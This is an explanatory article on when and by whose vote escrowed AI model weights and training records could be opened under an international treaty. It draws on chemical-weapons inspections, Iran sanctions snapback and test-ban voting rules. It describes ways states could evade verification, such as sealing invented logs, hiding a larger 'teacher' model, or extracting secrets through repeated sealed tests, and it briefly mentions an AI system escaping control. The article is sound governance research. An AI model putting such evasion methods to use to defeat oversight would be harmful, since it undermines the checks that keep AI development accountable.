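# When and by whose decision escrowed AI model material may be opened under a treaty

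## What is deposited and what it means to open it

In escrow, one party gives something of value to a neutral holder, who passes it on only when agreed conditions are met. Firms that depend on another company's software use escrow to secure access to the source code if that company fails. Under a similar treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), each member state would place material from its most capable AI models under seal, and other states could access it only in circumstances set by the treaty. The sealed material is the deposit, and the body or person that holds it is the custodian. Opening means any access to the deposit, from a test with a one-word answer to the release of a copy that others can read. The state that asks for an opening is the requesting state, and the state whose material would be opened is the inspected state. The arrangement's success depends mostly on the rule for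 opening, because a deposit that nobody can open gives other states no assurance, and one that any rival can open at will amounts to a forced transfer of technology.

### The contents of a deposit

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs large quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each portion. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, alter it or train it further without the developer's help.

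The training code is the program that adjusts the weights. It contains the developer's methods, and a rival could reuse it on later models. Training records show which data went into a particular run, how many chips it used and for how long, and what the weights were at intervals (these saved copies are called checkpoints). A decryption key is a short secret number used to turn a scrambled file back into a readable one. A state could encrypt everything else, keep the scrambled files at home and deposit only the key, perhaps split into key shares that are useless until enough of them are combined.

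An inspector who needs to know how a model was developed will usually learn more from the records than from the weights, which are what a thief would most want. This helps treaty drafters, because the part of a deposit that would settle a dispute is often not the most dangerous part.

Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Yet the openness that would give them this confidence can make a state less secure, a conflict that Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A deposit eases this tradeoff because the state commits to a fixed set of evidence without having to show it to anyone at the time. The state gives up the ability to rewrite its records after an accusation, and in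 return nobody reads them unless there is one.

Storing training data may expose medical files or classified intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to limit the exposure: encrypted storage inside the owner's jurisdiction, a retention period of perhaps days, or keeping only a random sample that the verifying side picks blindly. The short retention period suits continuous monitoring but would suit a deposit badly, because nothing would be left to open if an allegation arrived a year later.

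### How a commitment shows that nothing has changed

On the day of the deposit, the state also publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the file. A standard mathematical function called a hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, typically 256 bits. Changing one weight out of billions produces an entirely different code. To swap the file later without detection, the state would need two different files with the same code, and with a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. If the file is short enough to guess, such as a single line giving the size of a training run, outsiders could compute codes for likely values until one matched. The state therefore adds a secret random number *r* to the file *m* and publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function, revealing *r* only when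 somebody has to check the file against the code.

A commitment proves that the file has not changed since the day of deposit, but not that the file was what the state said it was. A state could seal invented logs or a weaker model than the one it uses, and the code would still match. It could also deposit a scrambled file that no key will decrypt into anything sensible, so a careful custodian would decrypt a sample before accepting the deposit.

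The remedy is to check the deposit against something outside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose checking that the code and weights under test are the same as those in training or in use. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier take a hash in one place and compare it with the state's claims elsewhere. Records that the depositing state did not produce alone would be better still. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, as raw evidence of what the chips were doing.

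### A dispute between two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for any training run. Suppose that a treaty adopts this ceiling and that State A has deposited a model with 70 billion weights. Its records list 2 trillion tokens of training data (tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure text). State B alleges that A used 4 trillion.

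Engineers estimate the operations in a training run of this type as roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

A says the run stayed under the limit, while B says it used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations and exceeded it. The weights file would be exactly the same size either way, and counting its contents would not show which account is right. The difference would be in chip time. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips at half their rated speed would need about 20 days for the run A describes and about 39 for the run B alleges. The dispute is therefore mainly about the records and whether anything independent confirms them.

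### Three degrees of opening

The mildest way to open a deposit is to check the commitment. The custodian recomputes the code from the deposit, compares it with the published one, and reports only "match" or "no match". In the dispute between A and B, a match would show that A has not doctored its records since the deposit, but B may never have accused A of doing so. A mismatch would be serious, though a damaged disk or a custodian's mistake could also cause one.

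A sealed test goes further by running a program on the deposit inside a protected computer and releasing only the result the parties agreed in advance to share. Scher and Thiergart describe the hardware for this, called a trusted execution environment. It is an isolated part of a chip that runs only code approved by both sides and reveals neither side's secrets to the other. Businesses are already working on a similar mechanism. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a model's owner states release conditions alongside the confidential weights, and a customer's machine can access the weights only if it is running the approved software. Access therefore depends on a software check and involves no vote or accused party.

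For B's allegation, the most informative sealed test would repeat part of the training. The test program loads one of A's checkpoints, trains it on the data recorded for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the results match for several randomly chosen stretches, A's description of the run is probably accurate, but it could still omit some training. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine re-running declared work with an account of all the chips in a data centre, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

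Another sealed test would check whether the deposited model is the one A uses, by giving it inputs from A's logs and comparing its answers with the logged ones. Small differences in rounding or random choices can make the answers differ even when the models are identical. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to comparison and find a fairly simple remedy for each.

Even a flawless test can examine only what A deposited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could evade the limit with a "teacher" model. The developer trains a large model above the limit, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below. The smaller model could pass every test in the deposit while the larger one was stored elsewhere. The protected computer is also a weak point. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing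 AI chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary*, a plain-language version of their study, still included the warning in 2026. A single yes-or-no result reveals very little, but a requesting state that can order test after test may slowly work out what the seal is meant to protect.

The last degree is the release of a readable copy. The weights in the example, at two bytes each, would take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying them leaves no mark on the original, every copy works as well as the first, and no inspection can establish that B has deleted them all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that a developer loses control of weights once they are published. Release to a single rival government is narrower than publication,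 but A is equally unable to recall the file. If the allegation turns out to be false, a court can order compensation and an apology, but it cannot make the weights secret again.

Supervised reading, in which an inspector looks at a file but takes no copy, is hard to class as either a sealed test or a release. Supervision does protect weights, because nobody can memorise 70 billion numbers, but a skilled engineer who spends an afternoon with the training code may remember its best idea. In Baker and colleagues' scheme for handling ambiguous findings, the verifier inspects code directly only after requests for clarification and a focused investigation, and they acknowledge that this inspection breaks confidentiality.

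### What a rule for opening must settle

The procedure starts with a trigger, an event that allows a request to go forward. Four kinds are common. A state may issue a challenge, a formal demand that needs no prior finding by anyone else. An incident report may start the procedure after an AI system has caused harm or escaped control; the CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a US-China channel through which such reports might one day pass. An intelligence allegation rests on satellite images, intercepted messages or an informant. A scheduled audit takes place on a set date and involves no accusation, so it is the easiest trigger for an inspected state to accept without losing face. B's complaint against A would probably be a challenge supported by an intelligence allegation.

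The treaty must then specify what evidence B has to bring, whether B may hide its sources, and who decides: B alone, A, a panel of experts, or a council, meaning the elected or appointed group of states that acts for the treaty body. It must set a time limit, because a decision could otherwise be delayed until it no longer matters. It also needs a penalty for B if B made the allegation in bad faith, and an appeal for A. The drafters must choose whether the appeal has suspensive effect, meaning that it halts the opening until somebody rules on it. This choice matters little for a commitment check, but for a readable copy the appeal is almost worthless without suspensive effect, since a victory after the release would come too late.

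### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force, and apparently no published AI proposal, contains a clause on opening a deposit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site at another party's demand), and three include re-running declared work, where a deposit would be most useful. None of the paper's policy categories is deposit or escrow. The comparison leaves out proposals that deal only with institutions, so one of those could contain such a clause. The closest wording is in two MIRI drafts, the agreement by Scher and colleagues and a treaty text with a similar *Article IV*. Under both, a state hands over unsealed checkpoints on request.

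The proposals concentrate on chips and the buildings that house them. Baker and colleagues outline six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, while the technical ones need development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that, generally, the mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly still need research, and those ready today have limited use for one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 further candidate mechanisms for policing research, including reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years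 of serious effort.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. For a deposit, this means that until states have a sealed test they trust, they would have to fall back on people looking at the files.

Governments have moved more slowly than the researchers. In November 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, describes mechanisms of varying maturity and calls for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

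### Visiting a site and copying a file

The nearest precedent is weapons inspection, in which one state holds something secret, a rival suspects a breach, and a treaty specifies when the rival may look. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two nuclear traditions that AI writers tend to mix. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes inside a state stay civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's compliance with mutual limits. B's complaint belongs to arms control, although a permanent custodian would resemble the agency in some ways. Panda and McKeon also hold that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. For example, in the 1963 test-ban talks, the American and Soviet positions differed only on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws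 warnings for AI from those talks.

Diplomats wrote these rules for site visits, so applying them to a deposit relies on an analogy. The analogy fails most clearly after the visit ends. Inspectors leave and what they saw slowly goes out of date, whereas a copied file remains usable by whoever has it. A rule that tolerates an occasional unjustified visit may therefore be far too lax for the release of weights, though it might be adequate for a sealed test.

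Inspection treaties set short deadlines partly because a host can clear out a building while diplomats argue. A deposit with a sound commitment will be the same next month, so opening it is urgent only if there is some continuing danger, such as a model still in use. But opening a deposit can reveal only what was put in it, whereas an inspector walking through a plant may notice a door that nobody declared.

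A state that hosts an inspection keeps physical control of the site throughout, so it can refuse entry and accept the political consequences. Once a custodian holds both the deposit and a working key, the inspected state can no longer physically block access, and whether the deposit is opened depends on who has the authority to instruct the custodian.

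## Opening on request unless the council blocks it

A treaty could let any member state instruct the custodian to open escrowed material. The request would also go to the council, and the opening would go ahead unless the council voted to block it. Arms controllers call this a "red light" rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one for short-notice inspections of sites such as factories, and the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme has a similar one for restoring sanctions.

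### Why let one state start an opening

The best argument for the rule is that if the council had to approve every opening, it could protect a powerful violator by failing to act. Some members depend on the accused state for trade or weapons, and others would rather not take sides. Under this rule, only a blocking vote can stop an opening, so their hesitation helps the accuser, and a small state with a well-founded suspicion does not have to find a majority willing to offend a large one.

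The rule should also deter violations. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the international lawyer Masahiko Asada argues that challenge inspections matter mainly as a deterrent, and that they deter only if they can take place at any time and have a real chance of finding something. Suppose, for illustration, that a sealed test would expose a false training record nine times in ten, but the council approves only one request in five. A state that cheats and comes under suspicion then has an 18% chance of being exposed (0.9 × 0.2). If openings are almost automatic, the chance is close to 90%. No improvement in the test could make up for a council that rarely allows its use. This calculation assumes that a suspicious state will request an opening, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first eight years.

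Speed matters less for deposits than for factories, because the deposit itself will not change. But a state that has hidden a longer training run can use a delay to wipe logs in its data centres or move an undeclared model elsewhere. A short deadline also stops the accused state from prolonging the debate until its accuser settles for less.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Paragraphs 8 to 25 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* set out the procedure. Any member state may request an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control, solely to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. States should first try to clear up their doubts by consultation, and a state asked for clarification has ten days to answer. But according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*,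 the requesting state need not exhaust these steps before it demands an inspection.

The requesting state sends its request to the council and to the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, at the same time. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the request to give the state concerned, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach with the information behind it, and the name of any observer. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The U.S. government reads the phrase "all appropriate information" as also allowing that state to withhold sensitive intelligence.

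The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks its form, but not whether the suspicion is plausible. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state correct the request. Preparations begin once the form is in order.

The council then has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and preparations continue while it deliberates. It may stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and only by a vote of three quarters of all its members. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. Members therefore debate defects in the request and do not have to decide whether the accused state is guilty.

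Twelve hours gives a council little time to decide whether to block a request. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where experts worked through a hypothetical case. The American delegation submits its request at 7:45 a.m., the chairman convenes the council at 1 p.m., and the members have until 7:45 p.m. to hear the staff's briefing and vote. Too few members vote to block the request.

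The inspected state must have at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry. The notice may come days after the request, although a state with a seat on the council will have known of the request from the start. The inspected state has no right to refuse the inspection. The U.S. government contrasts this with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, under which a state could refuse a challenge inspection.

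After the team lands, the two sides negotiate the site's boundary while the host, and later the inspectors, watch the exits. The host must let the team inside the requested boundary within 108 hours of its arrival. With the 12 hours' notice, that gives a violator about five days to clean up. Several experts whom Asada cites in Thakur and Haru thought this delay tolerable because traces of chemical agents are very hard to remove from equipment. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

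No national of either state may serve on the team. The requesting state may send an observer. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. The report goes to every member state. The council then considers whether there was a breach, whether the request was within the convention's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right to make the request. A state that abused this right may have to pay. Both states may take part in this review. If the council thinks further action is necessary, it can make recommendations to the conference of all member states.

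### Counting the votes

The council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 41 members. Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so a blocking vote needs 31. If the requesting and inspected states both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the number who must withhold their votes to keep the inspection alive is

39 − 31 + 1 = 9

The number rises to ten if only one of the two states has a seat, and to eleven if neither does. None of these members has to defend the request in public. Because the threshold is a share of all members, abstaining or being absent helps the requesting state as much as voting against blocking.

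The council usually decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, or 28 of 41 votes. If inspections needed that majority, the requesting state would need 28 governments to support it openly. Under the actual rule, the inspection goes ahead if nine governments don't vote to block it.

The seats are also distributed by region, and the group made up of Western Europe and like-minded states has ten of them. When a member of that group accuses another council member, its nine partners are exactly enough to defeat a blocking vote, even if every other voting member supports it. The African group, with nine seats, could do the same for a requesting state from another region. A deposit treaty that borrowed the three-quarters rule would need to consider its own regional groups before choosing a threshold, since the same fraction can make an opening almost impossible to block for a state with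 a loyal bloc but only likely for a state without one.

### From "anywhere, any time" to managed access

The rule began as a much stricter proposal. In 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, went to Geneva to present a draft treaty. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, describes it as a proposal for inspections at any time and place with no right of refusal, and says that it shocked other governments. Until then, states had monitored arms control agreements from a distance, with satellites and spies. According to the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*, the phrase "anywhere, any time" became attached to the American position, but the draft referred more narrowly to unimpeded access to places that the inspected state's government controlled.

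Over the following years negotiators argued about who should control this power. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The compromise was the 12-hour blocking vote, and the U.S. government acknowledged that the short deadline and high threshold could make an inspection difficult to stop. After an inspection, some of the developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States preferred to leave the judgment to each state. The final wording allows the council to "address" concerns about a breach but gives it no special power to declare one.

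Letting inspections go ahead automatically was acceptable partly because of managed access, the rules that let a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not breach the treaty. British officials tested this in practice inspections at government sites and, according to Tucker, concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access.

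The methods of managed access have close counterparts for deposited material. A sealed test that gives only a yes-or-no answer resembles a sample test that reveals only whether a chemical is present, and repeating randomly chosen stretches of a training run resembles inspecting randomly chosen buildings. But a factory's managers can negotiate access at each door as the inspectors reach it. The owner of a deposit no longer controls access to it, so the treaty would have to set the limits before anyone makes a request.

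The United States supported automatic inspections only within limits. The American constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, and the convention, reportedly at American insistence, allows a host to take such constitutional duties into account when it grants access. As Asada explains in Thakur and Haru, Congress went further in 1998 and authorised the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no right to refuse. A government that reserved this power for chemical plants would surely want it for its best AI models. The constitutional problem might be easier to solve for deposits, because the private companies that own many of the weights could consent to later tests when they hand the material over.

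### How UN sanctions on Iran came back

The Iranian case shows how reversing the default can prevent a veto from blocking action. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it broke its promises. The resolution therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

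Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the mechanism, known as "snapback". A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can take the matter to the deal's dispute procedure, which can last up to 35 days. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day period. If no member proposes a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president must propose one. The resolution needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no veto to pass. If none passes, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days without any further decision.

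France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing, among other things, a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. South Korea, which held the Council presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. It failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for talks. That proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports, and the 30 days ran out the next day.

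The draft lacked the votes to pass, but France or the UK could have vetoed it even if everyone else had been in favour. Both were among the accusers, so they could have stopped the Council from rejecting their own accusation. The chemical weapons rule is much fairer because it excludes both sides from the vote, and a deposit treaty should copy it.

### Who may start the clock

If one state's notice is enough to start the process, opponents of an opening will challenge that state's right to give notice. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant. Yet UN News (2025), in its summary of Resolution 2231, still included the United States among the participants. Listing the participants by name had not settled whether a state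 that leaves the deal keeps its rights under the resolution.

Britain, France and Germany had never left the Iran nuclear deal, but in 2025 Iran argued that they had forfeited their status as participants by violating it. Russia added that they had not completed the dispute procedure, which they had started in 2020 and then suspended. Britain replied that a participant only had to notify the Security Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance.

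The British position is the workable one for a deposit treaty. If a requesting state first had to prove its own good behaviour, State A could answer every allegation with a counter-allegation, and each opening would begin with a dispute about the requesting state's conduct. The treaty could reasonably require the requesting state to still be a member and to have an up-to-date deposit of its own, both of which the custodian could certify from its records on the day of the request. It should also specify whether a state that has announced its withdrawal can still make requests, and whether a state must try consultation before making one. The chemical weapons text is clearer than the Iran deal on consultation because it urges states to consult but expressly preserves their right to an inspection.

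Snapback also ran into trouble after the countdown ended. In June 2026 the permanent members were still divided over whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, although the UN secretariat held that they had applied again since 27 September 2025. The Secretary-General proposed members for the panel of experts that was meant to monitor the sanctions, but they were never approved. In September 2026 eleven members voted for an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

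The sanctions had returned by default, but the people who would monitor them still had to be appointed. An opening could stall in the same way if the council had to approve the testers, their budget or their software after each request. All three would have to be in place beforehand, along with a rule on whose judgment the custodian accepts when two groups of states disagree about whether the deadline for blocking has passed.

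### State B's request

In the running example, State B alleges that State A used twice as much training data as its records show. Suppose the treaty copies the chemical weapons rule, and both states sit on its 41-member council. B files its request at eight on a Monday morning. It identifies the deposit and the limit, gives its estimate of the run's true size, and asks for a sealed test of the training records. The custodian's staff check the form. The test goes ahead unless 31 of the other 39 members vote to block it by eight that evening.

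The program might divide the run into 3,000 stretches and repeat 30 of them, chosen at random. Repeating this 1% of a run that took about 20 days would take the same thousand chips roughly five hours. If A had concealed its extra training in a tenth of the stretches, the program would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one of them. B would learn only whether the repeated stretches matched the records.

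The rule that a request succeeds unless the council blocks it should apply only to commitment checks and sealed tests, not to the release of a readable copy. If it applied to release, one hostile state could expose another state's most valuable technology with the support or indifference of nine other governments. Under the chemical weapons rule, the requesting state gets a report from inspectors who are not its nationals, and the inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. A requesting state that received the weights would get far more than the convention has ever given anyone, and nobody could take the weights back if the request were later found to be abusive.

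Sealed tests are much safer, but less so the more of them B can order. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and A's weights amount to about 1.1 trillion bits, so B could never reconstruct them from such answers. But ten well-chosen questions can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, which might be enough to identify a valuable setting in A's training method. The convention doesn't limit the number of inspections a state may request. A deposit treaty would need to limit the number of tests, or to include a fixed list of permitted tests that reveal only whether the depositing state kept to the treaty's limits.

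This assumes that the protected computer is secure. If B can break into it, a sealed test amounts to a release, and 12 hours is far too little time for the council to examine the hardware. Sending people to read the files instead would put A's methods at risk. Until there is a sealed test that both sides trust, the only opening A could safely allow on B's word alone is a check of the commitment, which would not settle B's allegation.

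## Opening only after a vote in favour

Under an approval vote, which arms controllers call a "green light" rule, the deposit stays sealed until enough council members vote to open it. Abstaining or staying away therefore helps the inspected state, whereas under the chemical weapons rule it helps the requesting state. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions requires an approval vote for inspections, and so do two draft AI treaties from 2025.

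### Why one accuser might not be enough

Opening a deposit overrides a government's wish to keep some of its most valuable technology secret. A government is more likely to accept this from a large group of treaty members than from a single rival, and it may refuse to join a treaty that lets a rival open its deposit alone.

If the council wrongly refuses State B's request, B can return later with better evidence, but nobody can recall a copy of State A's weights that the council released by mistake. When governments are undecided, it is therefore usually safer to leave the deposit sealed, unless A is running a dangerous model while they deliberate.

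An approval vote should also make the result harder to dismiss. Suppose a sealed test finds that A's records are false. If B alone forced the test, A can reply that a hostile government chose the target and the timing. That reply is less convincing after 30 governments from several continents have read B's request and voted for the test. These governments might later have to impose sanctions, and any that voted for the test would find it awkward to ignore the result.

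*Article IV*, an American analysis of the test-ban treaty, reports that some states did not want satellite images and similar national intelligence to justify an inspection, because they expected the best-equipped states to use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on allowing such evidence, and the treaty does. But a state that presents it still has to persuade enough council members to vote for an inspection.

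The vote can also work against B. Members must vote before anyone has examined the deposit, so a vote to open it can look like a verdict against A, and cautious governments may abstain to avoid giving one. If the vote fails, A can claim it was cleared even though nobody has looked at its records.

### The Test-Ban Treaty's vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It provides for detectors that pick up seismic waves, sound and radioactive material, and for inspections on the ground at a member state's request (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). Paragraphs 34 to 53 of Article IV set out the inspection procedure (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Diplomats wrote it for suspected explosion sites, so applying it to escrow deposits is again an analogy.

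The requesting state sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must inform the accused state within six hours and ask it for an explanation, which it has 72 hours to provide. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, so it should have most of a day to consider the explanation. The chemical weapons council, with its 12-hour deadline, may have to decide before the accused state has answered.

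An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from the council's 51 members. The requesting and accused states may join the debate but may not vote. If fewer than 30 members vote in favour, preparations stop. If the council approves the request, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the date the council received it.

Because only votes in favour count, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If both states sit on the council, 49 members can vote, and the number who can defeat the request by withholding their support is

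49 − 30 + 1 = 20

Nine members could prevent a request from being blocked under the chemical weapons rule by not voting, whereas 20 members could block one under the test-ban rule in the same way.

The threshold also means that every inspection needs support well beyond the requesting state's friends, from at least four of the council's six regions. Africa has ten seats, as does the group made up of North America and Western Europe. Latin America and the Caribbean have nine, and the other three regions have seven or eight each. The three largest regions together have 29 votes, one short of the number required. On the chemical weapons council, the requesting state's own regional group may have enough votes to keep its request from being blocked.

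After the vote to begin, the council makes several further decisions, each within 72 hours. Under the treaty, the majority required and the outcome if the council fails to act vary by decision.

| Decision | Result if the council does not act | Votes needed to change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the inspection | No inspection | 30 |
| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days | Inspection continues | 26 |
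| Drill for samples | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | No extension | 26 |
| End the inspection early, on the inspectors' recommendation | Inspection ends | 34 |

A deposit treaty could usefully copy these separate decisions. The council might approve a sealed test, read the result, and vote again before letting anyone inspect the training code. B could not then gain access to everything in one vote on a modest suspicion.

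These thresholds would suit a deposit badly. Drilling is among the most intrusive things the inspectors can do, yet approving it takes four fewer votes than sending them. That may be reasonable at an explosion site, because by then the inspectors have learned something and the host has already let them in. For a deposit, releasing a readable copy should need more votes than running a sealed test. The deadline could also be longer than 96 hours, since delay does not damage the evidence in a deposit.

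### Where the number 30 came from

The negotiators first argued about the size of the council, because the council would decide on inspections. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Iran proposed 65 members and Australia 41, and a Moroccan ambassador suggested a compromise of 45. African governments complained that they had too few seats, and the chairman eventually added one seat for each of the six regions, making 51. The nuclear powers and several other states wanted guaranteed places but did not get permanent seats. However, the treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states chosen by criteria such as monitoring stations, technical expertise and financial contributions, on which the nuclear powers were likely to do well.

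The United States wanted inspections to be easier to start, while China wanted them to be harder. In August 1996 they settled on 30 votes out of 51, halfway between a simple majority (26) and two thirds (34). The number was a political bargain, so a deposit treaty has no technical reason to copy it.

It is also untested. The treaty is not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its council has never voted on an inspection, and nobody knows whether a requesting state could get 30 votes against a major power.

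A 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, went further in varying the threshold. It made investigations of a particular facility harder to start than field investigations of a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack. A visit to a laboratory or drug factory can expose commercial secrets unrelated to weapons, much as a search through A's training code might reveal methods unrelated to the size of the disputed run. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed, so these thresholds are also untested.

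### Two drafts for AI

Researchers at MIRI have proposed very different approval votes in two drafts. Both drafts concern inspections of suspected sites, so they too would apply to deposits only by analogy.

The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty's Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the treaty's member states elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto. An inspection needs "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight votes. But the draft also sets a quorum of two thirds, or ten members, so six votes could be enough if "majority" means a majority of those present. The draft does not specify whether the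 requesting and accused states may vote.

The researchers acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They offer the text as an illustration and describe many of its numbers as guesses. Its gaps are therefore unsurprising, but a real treaty would have to close them.

The later draft, by Scher and colleagues, starts with a council made up of the United States and China and requires consensus for every inspection. Either government could therefore block an inspection of itself or of an ally. The council can admit more members, but each new member would also have a veto. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same rule.

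Scher and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating power this way. The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security interests. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology develops. Requiring consensus protects the limits on training from short-term pressure to relax them. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical staff would have to give both countries all the information it collected, so an inspection would be only one of several ways to catch a violation.

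The argument about political reality is hard to answer, since a fairer treaty that Washington or Beijing refused to sign would verify nothing. The argument about protecting the limits does not apply to inspections, because a council that cannot agree to relax a limit leaves everyone bound by it, while one that cannot agree on an inspection lets the suspected violator avoid inspection.

The same draft contains a veto that does help verification. Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can stop the training by withholding it. A deposit treaty could similarly require A to complete a satisfactory sealed test before starting its next large run. A could still refuse the test, but it would then have to stop training.

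Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. That threat would be weak against the two countries best able to build a dangerous system. If one of them blocked an inspection, the other would still have its own intelligence, and the draft would allow it to take "protective actions" on credible evidence, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Vetoing a fairly harmless test could therefore leave the accuser to choose between accepting the risk and taking far more dangerous action.

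Barring the accused state from voting, as the Test-Ban Treaty does, would not solve the problem on a council of two. The other member, usually the accuser, would then decide alone and could open the material simply by requesting it. Only a larger council can exclude both states and still have members left to judge the request.

### One request under several rules

Suppose B asks for a sealed test of A's training records, and both states sit on a 15-member council. Of the 13 other members, seven favour the test, three oppose it and three abstain. B would vote for the test and A against it if the rules allowed them to vote.

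| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of all members can block the test | 12 to block | Test goes ahead, with 3 votes to block |
| Majority of all members, and B may vote | 8 to approve | Test goes ahead, with 8 in favour |
| Majority of all members, and B may not vote | 8 to approve | Deposit stays sealed, with 7 in favour |
| Majority of the 13 uninvolved members | 7 to approve | Test goes ahead, with 7 in favour |
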